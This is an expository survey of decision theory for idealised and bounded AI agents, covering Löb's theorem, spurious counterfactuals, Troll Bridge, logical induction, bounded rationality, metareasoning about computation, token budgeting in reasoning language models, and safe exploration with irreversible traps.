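By Löb's theorem, a sound system (one that proves only true sentences) can prove "if S is provable, then S" only for sentences S that it can prove anyway. This is odd, because the statement is true for every sentence S, so one might expect the system to prove it every time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which S is a contradiction, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

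Löb's theorem also creates a problem for formal models of knowledge, many of which assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge, the theorem and this assumption together make every sentence provable, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for such agents, and proposes two replacements that stay consistent.

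### Why the agent takes the $5

Let S be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns 0". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5, and so does the world.
4. The first half of S is therefore true. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not return 10.
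5. So if S is provable, S is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them too, and it proves "if S is provable, then S".
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(The agent's search is finite, so step 2 strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives one, which holds once the limit is large enough.)

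The proof is correct. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true in the logician's sense, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent's mistake is to use this statement to predict what would happen if it took the $10. Used that way, the statement is a spurious counterfactual, a false belief about an action that stops the agent from taking that action and so from finding out that the belief is false. Searching for longer doesn't help, because the agent would still find the proof.

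The same argument doesn't prove that the agent takes the $10, because the code treats the two bills differently. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof in favour of doing so, and otherwise takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this asymmetry is slightly cheating. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what it gets for taking each bill, starting with the shortest proofs, and then take the better bill. That agent gets the $10 here, because the correct payoffs follow almost at once from the world's code. But if the world were a long, convoluted program that always gave the same results, the correct proof would be much longer and the spurious one would not, so the agent might find the spurious one first.

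Making the agent a little unsure of its situation doesn't help much either. If it is 95% sure that it faces the two bills, it can still apply the same argument to the case where it does.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair, which Vladimir Slepnev reported in 2011. The agent first checks, for each possible act, whether it can prove that it will not take that act. If it finds such a proof, it takes the act immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

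Suppose the formal system proved "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". From the world's code, it can also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10". Together these imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. But if the agent found a proof that it doesn't take the $10, it would take it, making the proved statement false. A sound system proves only true statements, so it can't have proved the spurious sentence. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10. It also does well in Newcomb's problem if the predictor fills the opaque box by running the agent's code. The system can then prove that one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

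Slepnev's agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a proof exists. Without one, an agent with no time limit could search forever for a proof that doesn't exist.

A less blatant repair is to choose the order in which the agent looks for proofs. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that goes through the conceivable payoffs of each act in a fixed order, records the first one it can prove, and then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. The paper proves that, for each act, the agent records either the true payoff or the payoff it tried first. It can record a false payoff only if the proof system proves that it won't take the act. Every payoff for that act is then provable, so the agent records the first one it tries.

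Leaving ties aside, this agent takes the $5 bill exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill. For example, if it starts with $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill, it gets $5. If it starts with $10 for both, it gets $10. Benson-Tilsen also showed that the agent is guaranteed to take the best act, whatever the true payoffs are, if and only if it tries the highest conceivable payoff first for every act. This amounts to playing chicken, because a proof that the agent won't take some act would make that act look as good as possible, giving the agent a reason to take it.

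Benson-Tilsen doesn't find this fully satisfactory, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code.

The trick also works only when the agent is asking about itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to one. When an agent applies it to its own choice, it reliably finds the best policy whose outcome it can prove. But suppose the agent uses it to work out what would be best for a program that always returns Low, in a world where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. The procedure can prove that this program never returns Med, so it can prove "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If it checks Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein wonder what the question means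 in this case, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

### What proof search can guarantee

Modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) is a version of this procedure that uses provability logic to describe the agent, the problem and the outcomes. Provability logic is ordinary logic with one extra symbol, □, which means "it is provable that". A computer can work out whether any sentence in this logic is true, so it needs no halting oracle to calculate what a modal agent will do.

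*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that, under certain conditions, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival that can also be described in provability logic. The problem must be fair, meaning that agents who take the same act get the same outcome, and its fairness must be provable. The agent's formal system must be sound, and strong enough to prove which act the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. The system can then prove that if the agent takes the rival's act, it gets the rival's outcome. Modal UDT looks for the best outcomes first, so it acts either on this proof or on an earlier proof of an outcome at least as good. Because the system is sound, the agent gets the outcome it has proved.

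We can strengthen PA by adding an axiom that PA is consistent, then another that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. For any given problem and rival, finitely many of these axioms are enough.

However, no number of steps is enough for every problem. For any agent of this kind, someone can construct a fair problem that computes what that agent would do, then gives the second-best outcome to anyone who does the same and the best outcome to anyone who does something else. The agent therefore does worse on this problem than a trivial program that always does the opposite. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can get the best outcome on that problem, but it will lose in the same way on another. So no modal agent can match every rival on every fair problem. This failure may not be very damning, since the agent loses only because the problem contains a calculation slightly too hard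 for it. If someone told it the answer, it would do as well as its rival.

The guarantee also fails if the world predicts the agent by searching for proofs instead of running its code. Suppose one world pays a prize if PA proves that the agent goes left, and another pays if PA proves that it goes right. An agent that always goes left wins in the first world, and one that always goes right wins in the second. No modal agent wins in both, even if it knows which world it is in. Winning both prizes would require PA to prove that the agent chooses differently in the two worlds. But a modal agent's choice depends on the world only through what is provable. If PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable, and the agent would make the same choice in both worlds. A proof in PA that the choices differ would therefore give a proof in PA of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

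### Acts with probability zero

An EDT agent has a similar problem even though it doesn't search for proofs, because it uses probabilities conditional on the act. If it knows its own code and is certain that it will not do A, then P(S and A) and P(A) are both zero. P(S | A) is P(S and A) divided by P(A), so it is undefined.

A small amount of doubt gives the fraction a value, but the value may be absurd. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits. Suppose the right-hand path is worth 10 and the left-hand path 5, but an agent with damaged circuits goes on to lose 100. If the agent goes right only when damaged, its expected utility conditional on going right is 10 − 100 = −90. It therefore goes left unless it is damaged, which keeps the conditional expectation at −90. The calculation is correct, but it includes the loss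 from the damage, so it doesn't show that an undamaged agent would get 10 by going right.

The usual fix is to make the agent occasionally try each act at random. An agent that goes right one time in a hundred, for no reason connected with its circuits, soon learns that the path is worth 10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat its random acts as a special case from which it learns nothing about its ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest a rule close to playing chicken, in which the agent does something else if it is too sure of what it will do.

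Random trials can be dangerous and can also give the wrong answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an interviewer who can read the source code of an applicant for a security guard job. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would dismiss it as an anomaly. But an applicant who concluded from this that stealing pays, and planned to steal, would not get the job.

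### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem on which both the chicken rule and random trials fail, and Abram Demski tells it as a story about a troll. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll underneath will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, getting blown up is worth −10, and staying put is worth 0.

The agent follows EDT and is certain of anything it can prove. It also plays chicken, which means that if it gives either crossing or staying a probability of zero, it takes that act. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll considers the chicken rule a dumb reason to cross.

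Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. It therefore can't have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. This shows that if B is provable, B is true. The agent's own formal system can prove as much, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.
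6. The agent is now certain that the bridge would blow up, and it stays where it is.

The agent would have been fine if it had expected crossing to go well and crossed. It refuses because it is certain there would be an explosion, rather than cautious about a risk, so it would refuse even if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version with no troll. One act pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other always pays 5. The example is a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture about using the length of proofs to tell what would really follow from an act. The problem is fair, since the payoff doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. The optimality theorem implies that modal UDT gets 10 if its axioms include the consistency of PA. But it gets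 only 5 if the payoff depends on the consistency of its own, stronger system.

Random trials don't help, because the troll can also count crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason, and nearly the same proof still works. An agent that uses the logical induction algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time. Then it would find the proof and never cross again.

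One of Demski's readers objected that the reasoning is sane, because an agent that acts only on proofs would have to prove its own consistency before crossing, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski grants that such an agent has an excuse for staying put. He still thinks something is wrong with its certainty that the bridge would explode. A chess player has to work out where a move leads before deciding that only a lunatic would play it. A player who starts by assuming the move is mad may reject a good move for no other reason. An agent that can weigh probabilities doesn't have the excuse of needing a proof, so it should give some small probability to its logic being unsound, and cross.

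In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski blames what he calls the inferential theory, in which an agent works out the consequences of an act by adding "I do this" to what it knows and seeing what follows. EDT does this with probabilities, and proof-searching agents do it with axioms. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the same diagnosis. The obvious fix is to let the agent's expectations about an act differ from what it would infer if it learned it had taken that act. But Demski also has an argument that anyone could sell such an agent a set of bets on which the agent loses money whatever happens.

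Demski's solution is for the two kinds of expectation to agree in every real situation, without the agent calculating one from the other. Suppose both of such an agent's expectations for crossing are 10. The argument above supposes that B is provable, which would change what the agent infers from its crossing but need not change the expectation it acts on. The agent could still cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The proof then fails at step 3, so the two expectations don't have to differ. Demski has not yet constructed a theory that works this way in general.

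### Is there anything to get right?

Soares and Fallenstein thought that the remedy would have to be a theory of logical counterfactuals, an account of what would be true if a program returned something it logically cannot return. A deterministic program in a deterministic world can take only one act, so any definition of its best available act has to compare that act with logically impossible ones. The theory would have to specify which laws of logic to suspend and what else to change. If we suppose that the program returns a different answer, for example, we should suppose that an exact copy of it does too. The same goes for a copy written in another programming language, and perhaps for a program that imitates the original 80% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general way to find all these connections.

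One way to try to avoid the problem is to imagine a different program in the agent's place. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives the right payoffs when the world responds only to the agent's act, as with the two bills. He didn't adopt it because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar move for FDT and find that it still requires a logical counterfactual. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecast what the actual program would do, so the agent must also imagine a different forecast. They add that an FDT agent may not need a complete theory of logical counterfactuals, only the ability to answer questions such as "how would this prediction change if my algorithm had a different output?", which people seem to do fairly well.

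Others suspect that there is no fact about what would happen if a program acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear that their questions are meaningful. Jessica Taylor argues in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that in a sense no account could succeed, because anyone who reasons for long enough about an incoherent world will reach a contradiction. One of her alternatives is to treat "what I could do" as expressing only the agent's uncertainty about its own act and its belief that it controls that act. But such an agent probably has to play chicken to stay uncertain, which makes it vulnerable to the Troll Bridge problem. Her other alternative is to imagine that the agent had different source code all along. That world contains no contradiction, and a predictor in it would have read the different code.

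Demski compares the problem to probability theory. Its founders worked out which combinations of beliefs are coherent and left the rest to the individual. They would have got nowhere if they had first tried to find the one correct degree of belief for every situation. He thinks many different beliefs about untaken acts may likewise be permissible, with only a few constraints on how they fit together. On this view, the agent that refuses the $10 could still be making a mistake, even if no fact about an impossible world makes its belief false. Demski and Garrabrant argue that calling counterfactuals subjective does not remove the puzzle, since people easily take the $10 and nobody can yet say exactly how they do it.

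## How should an agent decide when it cannot finish the calculation?

Searching for proofs takes time, and an agent often has to act before it has proved anything useful. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can either take a sure payoff of 0.6 or bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Calculating that digit is probably beyond any machine. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

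Bayesian decision theory instead recommends only that the agent calculate the digit and then choose, because the digit isn't a matter of chance and the bet is worth exactly 1 or exactly 0. The laws of probability rule out uncertainty about the digit, since they require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is in fact 1, it is 1 in every logically possible world, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 1, and the agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that fully obeys these laws is logically omniscient, meaning that it is certain of everything that follows from what it knows.

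The usual defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them can fall for a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) repeat the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that this sets an impossible standard. Suppose you pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit you are trying to calculate is 1, and the bookmaker already knows that it is 0. Because mathematics fixes the digit, you lose in every logically possible world, so the sale counts as a Dutch book even though you could not have known better.

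### Beliefs as prices

The logical induction algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues keeps the idea of a Dutch book but limits the bookmaker's computing power. It treats each sentence of a formal language as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

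A trader is a strategy for placing orders based on the prices so far. It exploits the reasoner if its gains can grow without limit but its losses cannot, counting only outcomes compatible with the theorems proved so far. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if it cannot be exploited by any trader whose orders a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

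Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked only $5, and from then on it makes 50 cents a day forever. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to raise the price. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If A costs 20 cents, B costs 30 cents and the prover has shown that at least one of them is true, buying both costs 50 cents and brings in at least $1. The reasoner therefore has to learn how sentences are related, even when it can't prove or disprove any of them.

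The same argument applies to the binary digits of π. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is 1" at 40 cents for later and later digits, a trader could buy one share, wait for the prover to settle that digit, and then buy another. About half the shares would pay $1, so the trader would make an average profit of 10 cents per share. The price must therefore approach 50 cents, unless some polynomial-time strategy can predict the digits.

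The algorithm merges the traders into one, including more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the merged trader would neither buy nor sell. This could fail for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

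Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm finds patterns by trying every polynomial-time strategy, and there is no computable upper limit on how long it takes to settle on good beliefs. They also stress that it is not a decision-making algorithm, because there is no obvious way to focus it on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. They suggest that another program could manage the computing time and consult a partly trained logical inductor, but they haven't worked this out.

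### An offer that defeats an omniscient agent

An expected-utility maximiser could use these prices as its probabilities. That works for the bet on π, because the digit doesn't depend on what the agent does. In general, though, the agent also needs expectations about acts it won't take, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that the approach then faces the problem with counterfactuals described in the last section.

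They use a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer to show how serious the trouble can be. An agent chooses between option A, which pays 1/2 for certain, and option B, which pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is deterministic and omniscient and always takes the option that it knows to be better. If it is going to choose A, it knows this, so it knows that B is worth 1 and chooses B. If it is going to choose B, it knows that B is worth 0 and chooses A. Either way we get a contradiction, so no such agent can exist. Oesterheld and colleagues admit that the example is extreme, but games between agents who reason about each other have the same features.

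### Testing what each hypothesis promises

The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents avoids the contradiction by leaving out the rewards that untaken options would have given. Its agents face an endless series of decision problems. In each round, the agent picks an option, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to do well in the current round and ignores any effect on later ones.

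The agent also has a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that, in each round, recommends an option and predicts a reward for taking it. The list might contain every program that runs within some time limit. An agent is boundedly rational in this sense if it meets two conditions.

The first is that the agent must not overestimate. Over T rounds, its average overestimate is

(1/T) × the sum, over rounds 1 to T, of (estimate − reward)

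and in the limit this must not be above zero. The condition is weak by itself, since an agent could meet it by always choosing badly and expecting little.

The second condition, coverage, concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often. The agent may go on rejecting such a hypothesis only if it has evidence against it. It must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, and add up the results:

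record = the sum, over all tests, of (reward − promise)

If the agent rejects the hypothesis forever, this record must fall without limit. When a hypothesis's record stays near zero or rises, its promises have been accurate or too low, so the agent must eventually raise its estimate to match them.

In the π example, the agent chooses each round between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a bet on a new, very distant binary digit. Suppose the agent has tested each of three hypotheses 100 times, and half of the digits it bet on were 1.

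| Option recommended | Reward promised | Record after 100 tests | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payoff | 0.60 | 0 | Eventually estimate at least 0.60 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.49 | +1 | Eventually estimate at least 0.49 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.70 | −20 | May keep rejecting it, but must keep testing it |

The hypothesis about the sure payoff forces the agent's estimate up to at least 0.6. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least 0.6 on average. Betting on digits earns only 0.5, so the agent must take the sure payoff in nearly every round. It still occasionally bets to test the hypothesis that promises 0.7, but only in a vanishing share of rounds. If the sure payoff were 0.4, the agent would bet on the digits instead, because of the hypothesis that promises 0.49 and others that promise amounts closer to 0.5.

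The Simplified Adversarial Offer works out the same way. One hypothesis always recommends A and predicts a reward of 1/2, which is exactly right every time, so the agent must come to expect, and earn, at least 1/2. B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, and its unpaid reward of 1 is not counted, so the agent takes A in nearly every round.

Researchers who study learning more often require an agent to keep its regret low, where regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the regret is 1/2 in every round, whichever option the agent takes. The agent could reduce it by randomising in a way the environment can't predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should depend on having a source of randomness. They also show that minimising regret can lower an agent's earnings. In their version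 of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability p. Taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2, and taking two pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while an agent that always takes two has no regret but earns only 1/4.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy both conditions. It keeps an account for each hypothesis, which starts empty, and does the following in each round:

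1. It enters a bid for each hypothesis, equal to the reward promised or to the balance of the account, whichever is lower.
2. It takes the option that the highest-bidding hypothesis recommends, and uses the bid as its own estimate.
3. It subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the reward.
4. It pays a small allowance into every account.

A hypothesis that promises too much drains its account and can no longer win. The allowance gradually refills the account, so the hypothesis is tested again later. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, which guarantees endless tests. But the average amount paid out per round shrinks to zero, and the agent's total overestimate can never exceed the total paid out.

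The program needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. This is unavoidable, because a hypothesis with as much computing time as the agent could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow the recommendation and so would never test the hypothesis.

Several other results follow from the two conditions. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward in each round, it learns to earn at least that much on average. As a result, it is protected against Dutch books in the long run and learns to take one box if it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly. If the agent can't predict an option's rewards but their average is known, it learns to earn at least that average.

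A theorem also shows that when two such agents play the same game repeatedly, each gets, in the limit, at least the most it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. For nearly any pattern of play that gives both more than this, some pair of such agents comes arbitrarily close to it. Such agents can therefore learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They won't necessarily do so, because other pairs that satisfy the same conditions end up with other patterns of play.

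All these guarantees concern long-run averages, so they don't settle what an agent should do if it meets the bet on π only once. A hypothesis may also have to wait a long time before it can outbid others. One allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest pays 1/(n × i²) to hypothesis number i in round n. If other hypotheses regularly bid 0.5, hypothesis number 10 would have to wait more than 10²¹ rounds to outbid them. Paying 1/(√n × i²) also meets their requirements and cuts that wait to less than 1,000 rounds, but it permits more overestimation, and hypothesis number 1,000 would have to wait about 60 billion rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could state, for every problem, the best use of, say, ten hours of computing time.

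### What is a computation worth?

A more modest aim is to decide, during a single choice, whether to keep thinking. In the 1960s James Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed treating this as a decision too. The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to make in the final choice, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) develops the mathematics for computations that simulate an option to see how it might turn out.

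Suppose an agent has a safe option worth 1/2 and a risky one that pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent doesn't know the risky option's success rate, so it considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n simulations with s successes, its estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Before any simulation, the estimate is 1/2, so both options look equally good. One simulation is equally likely to succeed or fail. If it succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the agent takes the risky option. If it fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent takes the safe one. The agent can therefore expect

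1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12

which is 1/12 more than it could expect without the simulation. The simulation is worth running if it costs less than 1/12, or about 0.083.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule for when to stop. At each step, the agent assumes it can do at most one more computation before it acts, and it stops if no single computation is worth the time it takes. In the example, this rule always stops after one simulation. If the first simulation succeeded, a failure in the second would only bring the estimate back to 1/2, which is no reason to prefer the safe option. Neither result could improve the choice, so the second simulation looks worthless.

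But two more simulations can be worth running even when one is not. Suppose each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.01. After a success, the agent could run a second simulation and, only if that one fails, a third. The second has a 1/3 chance of failing. The third would then add 1/20 to expected utility, before subtracting the 0.01, since it would move the estimate to either 3/5 or 2/5. On average, the plan adds 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/60 and uses 4/3 simulations, which subtract 4/3 × 0.01, for a net gain of 1/300.

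Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the simple rule calls for another computation, the best possible policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also prove that in problems like this one, where the safe option is worth 1/2 and each simulation reduces utility by c, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c is 0.01.

Other problems have no such maximum. Suppose the agent knows that the risky option succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time. The evidence then depends only on how far simulated successes outnumber failures. Whenever the two are equal, the agent is as uncertain as it was at the start, and it can't recover the resources it has already used, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again. The best policy eventually stops with probability 1, but it will occasionally use more resources than the decision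 was worth.

Hay and colleagues used these ideas to design approximate rules for choosing simulations. In the game of Go, their rules beat a standard method from the theory of slot machines. That theory assumes that pulling a poor lever reduces the player's winnings. But simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so it makes sense to explore unpromising moves more freely.

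### Deciding how long to decide

Working out that a simulation is worth 1/12 also takes computation. The agent could first ask whether that calculation is worth doing, but that would take another calculation, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* examines this difficulty by comparing four standards of rationality.

A perfectly rational agent always does what maximises expected utility given its information. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move. An agent with metalevel rationality picks the best sequence of computations for each decision, but finding that sequence is often harder than making the decision.

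Russell and Subramanian recommend a fourth standard, bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the environments it will face. Time spent deciding what to compute counts against a program like any other delay. This stops the regress, because the program doesn't have to calculate whether its own method of deciding is justified. In the example above, looking further ahead gained an extra 1/300. If the extra calculation loses more than that each time, a program that always runs one simulation and then acts is better, even though it never calculates whether to run another.

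Russell and Subramanian prove that such programs can be constructed for a simple class of machines, and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility. They also define a weaker standard that is easier to meet for more complex systems. In general, someone still has to search for the best program. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who may face the same paradoxes, and that boundedly optimal agents are hard to design. The agents Oesterheld and colleagues propose are easier to construct but behave sensibly only in the limit. Russell and Subramanian also accept that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, in which case it could fail Benson-Tilsen's test of philosophical soundness.

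### Language models on a shared budget

Reasoning language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they face this problem whenever their computing time is limited. One way to train them uses the value of computation directly. *Rational metareasoning for large language models*, by De Sabbata and colleagues, introduced a training reward that *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes as follows:

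reward = log P(right answer, with the reasoning) − log P(right answer, without it) − γ × number of tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning, for a total penalty of 0.5. If the reasoning raises the chance of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is about 1.39 and the model earns a positive reward. If it raises the chance from 90% to 95%, the gain is only 0.05 and the model would have done better to answer immediately. Models trained this way learned to write less on easy problems and more on hard ones. Because they learned this habit in training, they don't have to calculate the value of each step as they go.

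This reward treats each question separately, but a model with several tasks and a fixed budget must also decide how to divide the budget among them. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, using mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The models saw every question and its point value at the start, could work in any order, and had one token budget for the whole exam.

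The models mostly worked through the questions in the order printed and ran out of budget. The rank correlation between a question's position and when the models worked on it was 0.68, where 1 would mean strictly in order. A question's point value had almost no effect on how much effort the models gave it. The open-weight models seriously attempted 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest.

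Fan and colleagues tested whether the models at least chose the right questions. They gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, to find which ones offered it the most points per token. In one set of 10-question exams, the questions the models worked on overlapped with the most rewarding ones by 59%, exactly as much as a random selection would. The models spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the large separate budget. Instructions to plan ahead led most models to attempt more questions, but the models still gave little weight to points. The two DeepSeek models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hardest, least valuable questions came first than when the easy, valuable ones did.

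Training can improve this, as *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) showed with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. Each test had three mathematics problems, which the model had to answer in order within a shared budget. Before each problem, the model either predicted whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or chose to skip it. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, labelled with their actual length, and on problems it repeatedly failed, labelled as ones to skip. They then used reinforcement learning, giving one point for each correct answer whose length the model had predicted correctly.

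The table shows average scores out of 3 on tests that put harder problems early. The training budget was 1,024 tokens, so the 512-token tests were new to the model.

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions, no length labels | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning for correct answers only | 1.19 | 0.68 |
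| Fine-tuned with length labels and skipping | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Full method | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

With 512 tokens, the small model beat two much larger ones, but most of its improvement came from fine-tuning on correct solutions without any length labels. The trained model also scored far higher than the untrained one with 4,096 tokens, a budget large enough that it hardly mattered, so some of the gain reflects better mathematics or tidier answers. The clearest evidence that predicting solution length helps comes from comparing the two versions trained with reinforcement learning. The version rewarded only for correct answers did slightly better at the budget it had trained on, but it lost over 40% of its score when the budget was halved, while the full method lost 17%.

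Zhao and colleagues point out that their model can't try a problem briefly and then decide whether to continue, which is the kind of step that can be worthwhile in Hay and colleagues' theory. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives an agent more freedom by building in an explicit choice of what to work on next. With three frontier models on four benchmarks, this agent beat the alternatives in every matched comparison at the main token budgets. It also used more of its budget, so part of its advantage may come from using tokens that the other agents left unused.

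## How can an agent learn about untried actions without a fatal mistake?

The agents that Oesterheld and colleagues designed must keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than they expect to earn. This is harmless when every round starts afresh, as in their theory. But if testing a hypothesis meant drinking from an unlabelled bottle, the first test might kill the agent. Benson-Tilsen noticed this conflict on his own list. An agent that never tries an act may never correct a false belief about it (a spurious counterfactual), yet some acts are traps, meaning that their bad consequences can never be undone.

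### Regret, and what one trap does to it

Learning theorists usually judge trial and error by regret, and the simplest place to see it is a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. In each round the agent pulls one arm and receives a reward. After N rounds,

regret = N × (average reward of the best arm) − (total reward the agent can expect to collect)

If one arm pays 0.7 on average and the other 0.3, an agent that always pulls the second has a regret of 0.4 per round forever. So may an agent that pulls each arm once and sticks with the luckier one. A standard remedy, which Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out, is to give each arm the score

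average reward so far + 2 × √(ln N / number of pulls so far)

and pull the arm with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for arms the agent knows little about. If a high score is deserved, the agent is pulling a good arm. If it isn't, the pull supplies evidence that will bring the score down, which can't happen too often.

With two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, the expected regret of this method over N rounds is at most 8√(2N ln N) + 6. The average expected regret per round is therefore at most about 0.34 over 10,000 rounds, 0.042 over a million and 0.005 over 100 million, and it approaches zero as N grows.

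In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, the other leads to 0 in every later round, and nothing indicates which is which. Whatever the agent does, including tossing a coin, there is a version of the problem in which it picks the wrong action with probability at least 1/2. In that version, its expected regret over N rounds is at least N/2, so the average per round never falls below 1/2.

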